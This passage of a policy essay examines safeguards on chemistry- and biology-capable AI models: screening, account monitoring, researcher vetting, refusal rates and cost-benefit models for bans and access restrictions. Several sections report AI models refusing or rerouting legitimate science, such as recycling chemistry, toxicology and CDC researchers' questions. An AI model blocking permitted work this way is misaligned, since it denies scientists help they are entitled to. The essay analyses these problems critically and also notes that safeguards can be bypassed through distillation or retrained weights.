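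Next, the provider can screen the answer. This depends less on guessing the user's motives, because the provider can check whether the text itself contains something too dangerous to give to the public. Screening can catch a hazardous answer to an innocent-looking question, and it also works for the specialised chemistry programs that can't refuse requests. But it may also remove an answer that an antidote researcher needs.

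Account monitoring has the most evidence to work with, because it can connect requests made weeks apart. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the users had reportedly hidden their locations and obscured the purpose of their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that this pattern was enough for Anthropic to cut them off, even though the company didn't know whether they wanted a weapon. A provider can also restrict an account instead of closing it. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. The drawback of monitoring is that it often works only after the provider has given some answers, which it can't take back.

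Determined people can defeat any of these safeguards some of the time, so providers use several at once.

### Current practice at three companies

Anthropic adds safeguards when it treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights.

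When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. An August update let through many more questions about health and education, but Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic says this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

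Anthropic describes these as biology safeguards, but they also affect chemists. Toxicology and molecular design are central to medicinal chemistry, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that at launch the system also rerouted questions about chemical research. The August announcement does not mention reaction chemistry or synthesis planning, so it is unclear how the safeguards would affect a chemist whose work does not involve biology.

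Anthropic gives approved researchers wider access. In 2025 it exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had adequate information security. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals a version called Claude Mythos. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and at that time only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, it had moved the programme to a newer model, which it describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

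OpenAI has instead made a separate model for scientists. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a life-science research model that combines chemistry with protein engineering and genomics, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a later update that strengthened its medicinal chemistry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit to qualify, have controls for governance, compliance and preventing abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure, managed environments. OpenAI first accepted only US enterprise customers, but opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026.

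OpenAI uses the "High" threshold described earlier to decide when its general models need extra biological and chemical safeguards. The company told the Financial Times that it trains its models to handle dual-use biological requests safely and continuously monitors for abuse (*One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, republished in The Irish Times).

The same article reports that Google DeepMind also vets users for advanced capabilities, monitors accounts and has a team that investigates suspicious activity. After The New York Times published examples of chatbots giving scientists dangerous biological information, Google said its newer models would refuse some of the more serious prompts, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

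One weakness of Anthropic's fallback system is that it depends on the second model being less capable. In a protein-design test that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. Sending a dangerous request to a model that is nearly as capable would achieve little unless that model also had strong safeguards.

### How often safeguards stop the wrong people

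In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) sent 512 scientific prompts to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20% and GPT-3.5-turbo 10%, while an open-weight model from Mistral tried to answer every prompt. These figures don't separate justified refusals from mistaken ones, and some refusals may have been justified, since 86% of the prompts concerned controlled substances.

The refusal that helped to motivate the study is harder to defend. Claude would not discuss any chemical method of recycling plastic, saying the chemicals could also harm the environment. That reasoning would rule out discussing nearly all industrial chemistry. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

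But the problem returned with Fable 5. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic had expected complaints and acknowledged in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. If the new classifier still catches what the old one was meant to catch, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks in those tests involved requests that Anthropic has since decided to allow. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. But the announcement doesn't include the share of harmful requests missed before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened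 protection.

A fallback frustrates users less than a refusal because they still get an answer, but the answer may be much worse. A toxicologist whose questions to Fable 5.1 always trigger the classifier is effectively using Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5, which handled Fable's rerouted biology tasks.

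The average user would barely notice the safeguards. On the same test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. A company could truthfully report that its safeguards lowered the model's science score by less than one percentage point, even if they made the model far less useful to toxicologists.

Reflection AI's published figures for Beam, given earlier, amount to error rates of 11.1% on harmful requests and 18.5% on harmless ones. Those rates cover all types of harm, not only chemistry. The second is probably much lower in everyday use, because test-writers often choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. DualChem found that models often answered questions they had identified as dual-use, but this doesn't provide an error rate for chemistry, because those questions all had legitimate uses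 too.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. A first-hand account would be needed to judge what the researchers asked and whether the block delayed their work. If the report is accurate, safeguards meant for other people blocked staff at an agency that should pass any reasonable vetting. As with the refusals during the Hugging Face attack, the remedy is to approve such users before an emergency.

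### A million chemistry questions

Even an accurate screen will mostly stop honest people if malicious questions are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 chemistry questions and 100 are malicious. Its screen catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore stops 95 malicious questions and misses five. But there are 999,900 legitimate questions, and 1% of those is 9,999. The share of flagged questions that are malicious is:

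95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A provider that treated every flag as evidence of a crime would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The table shows what three possible improvements might do, each starting from the original screen:

| Screen | Malicious questions stopped | Malicious questions missed | Legitimate questions stopped | Malicious share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
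| 85% fewer false flags | 95 | 5 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Second check on flagged questions | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
| Exemption for vetted laboratories | 94 | 6 | 3,999 | 2.3% |

The second row uses the 85% figure from Anthropic's update and assumes that the classifier catches as many malicious questions as before. The third row adds a slower, more careful check of the flagged questions, which confirms 95% of the malicious ones and releases 95% of the legitimate ones. This check releases about 9,500 legitimate questions but also lets through five more malicious ones.

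Monitoring accounts instead of single questions can make it much easier to distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones. If the original screen's errors were independent, someone who asked ten legitimate questions would have about a 0.4% chance of being flagged twice or more, while someone who asked ten malicious ones would almost certainly be flagged that often. This is the main advantage of monitoring, since a weapons project probably requires many questions.

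The classifier's errors are not independent for every user, though. Someone who studies nerve poisons may set it off with nearly every question, because all the questions are on that subject. A system that only counted flags couldn't distinguish this person from an attacker, and more information about the questions wouldn't necessarily help.

### What vetting changes

Vetting gives the provider information from outside the conversation. For example, the provider learns that a person studying nerve poisons works at a real hospital laboratory, and that somebody there is responsible for how staff use the model. The provider can then allow questions that would be alarming from a stranger.

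The last row of the table assumes that vetted laboratories sent 6,000 of the wrongly flagged questions and one of the malicious questions that the screen had caught. Exempting those laboratories from the screen restores 6,000 legitimate answers but lets one more malicious question through. That question may be more dangerous than most, because a malicious insider may have the training, equipment and materials that an anonymous amateur lacks. Vetting would probably have approved the scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who, the FBI concluded, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial.

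A provider can reduce this risk by relaxing only the safeguards that obstruct a person's work. Anthropic says that participants in its life-sciences programme get safeguards designed for professional research while all its other safeguards stay in place. A laboratory that tests pesticides, for example, might need toxicology but not virology. The provider could also keep monitoring the laboratory's account. Another option is to use the reduced and full versions of a model described earlier and give the full one only to users who pass vetting.

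### Why these controls don't follow downloaded weights

GovAI categorizes monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards, which operate where a provider runs the model for its users. They don't apply to copies that people run themselves from downloaded weights. Refusal training remains in those copies, but users can undo it. A developer could publish a classifier along with the weights but would have no practical way to make people run it.

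Vetting people before they download a model would help only until one of them shared the file. The developer also couldn't withdraw access from a user who later behaved suspiciously, which the provider of a hosted model can do in minutes.

Controls on a hosted model can also fail through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers. Anthropic warns that people can then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. If the new model were open-weight, the original provider's screening and vetting would not protect anyone from it. Detecting fake accounts can therefore help prevent distillation as well as catch individual attackers.

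### Privacy and fairness

The privacy objection to vetting is strongest in drug research. A company's questions to a model can reveal which compounds it is developing, sometimes before it has applied for a patent. A provider that monitors for misuse may need to keep those questions, and the records could leak or a court could order their disclosure. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for customers who use Mythos models.

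Anthropic's answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store prompts and responses on cloud infrastructure they control, where automated systems monitor them. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as a promise to retain no data, and it planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

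Self-review addresses a drug company's worry about its trade secrets. But it is a weaker safeguard if the customer is the problem, as might happen when an institute has an undeclared weapons programme. It also doesn't help students or independent chemists who have no cloud infrastructure for storing the records. Providers could offer those users shorter retention periods and strict limits on who reads their questions, although the users would still have to trust the provider.

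One objection to vetting is that it unfairly favours institutions that already look respectable. A large drug company can easily meet OpenAI's requirements for governance and secure environments, but a three-person laboratory may be unable to. Nationality can matter too. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations at first and is coordinating its expansion abroad with the US government, so a chemist's access may depend on diplomatic relations as well as the quality of the work.

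According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material and that AI developers can build on them. Developers would then not have to invent a new way to decide whom to trust, and it makes sense to ask more of people who want more dangerous help. But this does little for researchers whose institutions have no such protocols. Universities or public agencies could vouch for smaller groups. For chemistry, the national authorities that carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention might be able to do this, since they already deal with many facilities that handle controlled chemicals.

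Supporters of vetting can also point out that people who fail it usually keep access to a general model, and that screening everyone equally would leave more scientists without help. But a laboratory in a poorer country would still compete against laboratories with better tools.

Another complaint is about the use of a person's history. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that if every new model had Fable 5's original safeguards, a past interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals on every subject. This is a critic's prediction, not a measured result. The worry is reasonable, though, because monitoring depends on treating some patterns of past behaviour as suspicious, and a scientist who legitimately studies poisons may leave a similar record to someone learning to use them.

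Providers could answer much of this complaint by telling users when a safeguard has restricted them and letting them appeal to a person who understands the field. Providers would have to keep some details vague to avoid helping people evade the safeguard, but appeals could still correct mistakes. Successful appeals would also give providers examples of wrongful refusals to use in retraining their classifiers.

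## Weighing the options with numbers

Exam scores, refused questions and prevented attacks are hard to compare because they have no common unit. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff provides one by weighing the harm a measure prevents against the legitimate use it blocks. Nobody has measured most of the quantities required to do this for chemistry, but hypothetical figures can still show which quantities determine the choice between a ban, a filter and a controlled service.

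### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The ratio of harm to benefit equals 1 when the two match, and rises as misuse gets worse. Both totals include effects on other people. Spam filters, for example, benefit almost everyone who uses email. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it.

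The Targetedness Ratio compares what a measure does to misuse with what it does to legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The first fraction measures accuracy by dividing the share of targets caught by the share of everything else wrongly flagged. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, which gives about 2.9. The invented chemistry screen described earlier caught 95% of malicious questions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, which gives 95. The second fraction covers what happens after a request is flagged. If it is sent to a weaker model, a toxicologist might lose half the value of the answer and an attacker nearly all of it.

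Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of targetedness inverts the ratio in their equation. It divides the percentage fall in the value of use by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse. A measure that prevented 50% of the harm and removed 1% of the value of use would score 50 under the equation but 0.02 under the verbal definition. The equation is the version to use, because they treat a high ratio as favourable.

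If a measure prevents a share *p* of the harm H and destroys a share *d* of the legitimate value U, the formula reduces to *p*H ÷ *d*U. When this ratio is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the value destroyed.

### Three conditions and the toxin case

In a summary of their paper, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of three conditions hold: the harm is serious, the alternatives are inadequate, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They also say it may become wise not to develop or release certain dual-use systems at all.

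Serious harm raises the Value Ratio, and a targeted method raises the Targetedness Ratio. But the formula does not include the condition about other measures, because it compares each measure only with doing nothing.

Their chemical example is toxin prediction, which they illustrate with the MegaSyn exercise and think meets all three conditions. Besides the toxicity filter and exemptions described earlier, they suggest that a hosted service's provider could log what each user generates. Police might then be able to use the logs to stop an attack during planning or trace the attacker afterwards.

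Anderljung and Hazell don't put numbers on this case. The filter might be fairly accurate, since most drug developers are trying to avoid highly toxic compounds. Its effect on misuse is more doubtful. MegaSyn's developers used public data and software, so someone with similar skills could build a similar tool and never use the hosted service. Anderljung and Hazell end by calling for empirical estimates of the tradeoff.

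### An invented example

Suppose the legitimate use of a chemistry-capable model is worth 1,000 units a year. H is the expected harm from its misuse in the same year, found by multiplying the probability of each kind of misuse by the damage it would do and adding the results. H includes only harm the model adds, so an attack that would have happened anyway doesn't count.

Net benefit = share of harm prevented × H − share of use lost × 1,000

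All the figures in this table are invented:

| Measure | Use lost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 90% | 60% | 0.6H − 900 |
| Broad filter | 30% | 40% | 0.4H − 300 |
| Narrow filter | 2% | 10% | 0.1H − 20 |
| Access restriction, hosted model | 3% | 50% | 0.5H − 30 |
| Access restriction, open-weight model | Up to 3% | None | Never above zero |

Because of substitution, the ban neither prevents all the harm nor destroys all the legitimate use.

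For a hosted model, access restriction breaks even at H = 60, where 0.5H = 30. No other measure breaks even until H reaches 200. Access restriction is always better than the broad filter, because it prevents more harm and destroys less use, and it is better than the narrow filter when H is above 25. Only the ban prevents more harm than access restriction, and the two are equal at H = 8,700, where 0.6H − 900 = 0.5H − 30. The best choice is therefore to do nothing when H is below 60, restrict access when it is between 60 and 8,700, and ban the model when it is higher.

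For an open-weight model, doing nothing is best when H is below 200, the point at which the narrow filter breaks even. The narrow filter is best from there until H reaches about 933, when the broad filter becomes better (0.4H − 300 = 0.1H − 20). The broad filter is then best until H reaches 3,000, when the ban becomes better (0.6H − 900 = 0.4H − 300).

By this calculation, a hosted model with access restriction can be better than a ban even if it does more harm than good. If H were 5,000, the restricted model would do 2,500 units of harm a year and 970 units of good, a net loss of 1,530. The net loss under a ban would be 1,900, because people who found a substitute would still do 2,000 units of harm and only 100 units of use would remain.

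### A ban against the next-best measure

In this example, the ban looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing once H exceeds 1,500. At H = 2,000, the ban has a net benefit of 300, while restricting access to a hosted model has a net benefit of 970. A government that chose the ban because it was better than doing nothing would give up 670 units of net benefit.

A government that could restrict access should consider what a ban would add. Moving from access restriction to a ban eliminates another 870 units of use and prevents another 10% of the harm. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of draft US guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends this kind of comparison, with total and incremental net benefits for alternatives of different stringency.

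It also warns against treating benefit-cost ratios as indicators of net benefit, and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff is such a ratio. At H = 10,000, access restriction scores about 167 and the ban about 7, but the ban has the larger net benefit, 5,100 units against 4,970. The formula can therefore be used to test whether a measure is better than nothing, but not to choose the best measure.

The next-best measure may also be a combination of access restriction and the narrow filter. If their effects were independent, using both would prevent 55% of the harm and destroy about 4.9% of the use. A ban would then be the best choice only if H were above about 17,000. In practice, the two measures would probably stop some of the same people, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

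### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Best choice, hosted model | Best choice, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing below 60, access restriction to 8,700, ban above | Nothing below 200, narrow filter to 933, broad filter to 3,000, ban above |
| Stronger substitution: the ban prevents 45% of harm, not 60% | Nothing below 60, access restriction above | Nothing below 200, narrow filter to 933, broad filter to 12,000, ban above |
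| Weaker safeguards: access restriction prevents 20%, not 50% | Nothing below 150, access restriction to 1,350, broad filter to 3,000, ban above | No change |
| Better filters: the narrow filter prevents 40%, not 10% | Nothing below 50, narrow filter to 100, access restriction to 8,700, ban above | Nothing below 50, narrow filter to 4,400, ban above |

Stronger substitution can remove the case for banning a hosted model. The ban's advantage in harm prevented is only ten percentage points, and the ban is the better choice only when H exceeds 870 divided by that advantage. If the advantage fell to five points, this threshold would double from 8,700 to 17,400. If it fell to zero, the ban would not be the better choice at any level of H.

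Substitution would probably weaken the other measures too, because an attacker blocked by a classifier can also try another model. If every measure prevented half as much harm, all the thresholds in the original example would double, but the order of the measures would stay the same. If chemists and attackers found substitutes equally easily, the harm prevented and the use lost would shrink together, so the thresholds would not change. The ranking depends on whether chemists or attackers switch faster, which is the comparison Commey makes. In a simplified version of Commey's model, releasing a model can become better than controlling it once adversaries switch fast enough. But if opportunists would do enough damage with a released model, control is better however fast adversaries switch.

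The ban ranks above access restriction if the safeguards are weak enough. At H = 4,000, access restriction on a hosted model has a net benefit of 1,970 in the original example, compared with 1,500 for the ban. If the safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, the net benefit of access restriction would fall to 770, and the ban would be the better option. The value of H above which the ban is the best option falls as safeguards get weaker, but only to 3,000. It stays there once they prevent less than 31% of the harm, because the broad filter is then the best alternative to the ban.

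Better filters matter most for open-weight models. A narrow filter as protective as the broad one would replace it completely and raise the threshold for a ban from 3,000 to 4,400. No published experiment has shown a chemistry filter that good, and Wei's account of Anthropic's later tests suggests that narrow filtering protects much less. For hosted models, such a filter would change little, because access restriction would still be the best choice for nearly the same range of harm.

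### Estimating the harm

The expected harm, H, is the hardest number to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, and should separately estimate the harm that would occur without AI and the harm that AI adds. It applies this approach to cyberattacks and biology, but not to chemistry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much such an estimate requires. Its nine risk models break attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

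Errors in these estimates multiply. If each of the four could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, an H calculated as 700 could be anywhere from about 9 to 57,000. That range includes values at which a hosted model needs no measure and values at which a ban would be best.

For rare catastrophes, the best policy can depend on the probability alone. Suppose a chemical attack would do a million units of harm. If the model adds a 1-in-20,000 chance of an attack each year, H is 50 and the hosted model needs no restriction. At 1 in 1,000, H is 1,000 and access restriction is best. At 1 in 100, H is 10,000 and a ban is best. Chemical attacks are too rare for anyone to tell which of these probabilities is right by counting attacks.

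Policymakers can use break-even analysis, which means working out how large the harm would have to be to justify a measure, then judging whether harm that large is plausible. The research organisation RAND used this method in 2007 for a proposed US rule on travel documents at land borders, because it considered the available data and methods inadequate for estimating the benefits of anti-terrorism rules. The thresholds in the invented example can be used in the same way. In that example, access restriction is the best choice for a hosted model over a range in which the highest value is 145 times the lowest, which suggests that a rough estimate may be enough to justify it.

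But break-even analysis still requires an estimate of how much harm each option would prevent. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), which considered limits on dual-use chemicals that people can make into bombs, notes that the method does not by itself show that a rule would lead to its expected benefits. Analysts would still need evidence that a ban prevents 60% of the harm rather than 45%.

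Commey's results also show how easily an analyst's choices can shape the answer. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions drawn from a narrow range, then did the same with medium and wide ranges. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of the narrow combinations, 18.3% of the medium ones and 32.3% of the wide ones. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that controlled access is the right policy.

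### Released weights and uneven losses

The example assumes that H stays the same, but a government might learn more about it after a model is in use. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that H is 10,000 and otherwise it is 20, and the government learns which is true after a year. If H is 10,000 and the model is hosted, authorities can restrict access or ban the model, and either measure is worth about 5,000 units a year. If the weights are public, neither measure would do much. The ability to respond is therefore worth about 500 units a year on average, and openness would have to add at least that much value to make up for losing it.

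Economists call this option value. Sunstein (2008) explains it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which the authorities must decide whether to open a redwood forest to logging. Since nobody can undo the destruction of the forest, it is worth paying something to wait until the forest's value is clearer.

Commey accounts for this by subtracting a one-time penalty from the value of releasing a model's weights. With a penalty of 0.38 for release with safeguards, immediate release scores −1.112 and controlled access −1.459, where higher is better. Raising the penalty to about 0.73 would reverse that order. All these values are illustrative, so the recommendation can depend on a number that nobody has measured.

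Adding up gains and losses also doesn't show who bears them. In the example, the 20 units lost under the narrow filter could mean a slight inconvenience to everyone or the loss of an essential tool for a few antidote laboratories. If those laboratories bore the entire loss and a government gave it three times the usual weight, the filter would have to prevent 60 units of harm instead of 20, and its break-even point would rise from 200 to 600.

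US guidance on counting distributional effects has changed more than once. An edited draft from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2023) shows the old and new wording together. The old wording described the option with the largest net benefits as the most efficient one, "ignoring distributional effects", while the new wording included those effects. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, reports that the government finalised the revision in November 2023 and rescinded it in January 2025. A regulator that followed the older approach could still publish separate figures for drug companies, small laboratories and the people an attack might harm.

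### Precaution and lost medicines

A supporter of precaution might object that a government should not wait for a good estimate of H. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument by Grant and Quiggin that applies when the consequences of one option are well understood and those of another depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the uncertain option look better than it is. Open-weight models fit this description because their developers cannot foresee everything people will do with retrained copies. The Centre for Future Generations adds that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that these models are safe.

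*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI as a whole, using Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to justify regulation even without conclusive evidence. But the paper addresses a threat to humanity's existence, and a chemical attack would be a far smaller danger.

How much this changes the policy depends on how strong a version of the precautionary principle one accepts. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, does not object to weak versions, which hold only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. Weak versions could easily support access restriction or a narrow filter, because both have small downsides in the example. The strongest version he describes would prohibit an activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters could show that it posed no appreciable risk. No developer of a chemistry-capable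 model could show that, so the result would be a ban.

A government could also build precaution into the calculation by giving catastrophic harm extra weight. If it counted every unit of misuse harm ten times, a ban on a hosted model would become the best choice at an H of 870 instead of 8,700. People do give large losses extra weight when they buy insurance, but Sunstein's example of this doesn't justify a weight of ten. He notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, which shows only that they will pay about 1% more than the expected loss of $19.80.

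The main objection is that a ban can also cause deaths. Sunstein's example is the "drug lag", in which slow, cautious approval of medicines protects some patients from badly tested drugs but denies others treatment that would have helped them. If a ban on chemistry models delayed a cancer drug by two years, the resulting deaths would be as irreversible as those from an attack. A strong precautionary principle would then forbid both the model and the ban. If a government gave the same tenfold weight to lives lost through delay, and those lives made up most of the 1,000 units, the thresholds would return roughly to their original values.

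The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution-Bashing* answers this kind of objection by arguing that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. For example, saving energy instead of drilling for oil at sea avoids a possible catastrophe without creating a comparable danger. This is a good defence of precautions that sacrifice little, but it is much less convincing for a ban that would take toxicity predictors and synthesis planners away from drug developers.

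Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get the time back, so the important questions are how serious the loss is and whether people can still change course. By that test, a ban is easier to correct than releasing a model's weights, although repealing the ban could not help patients who had already died.
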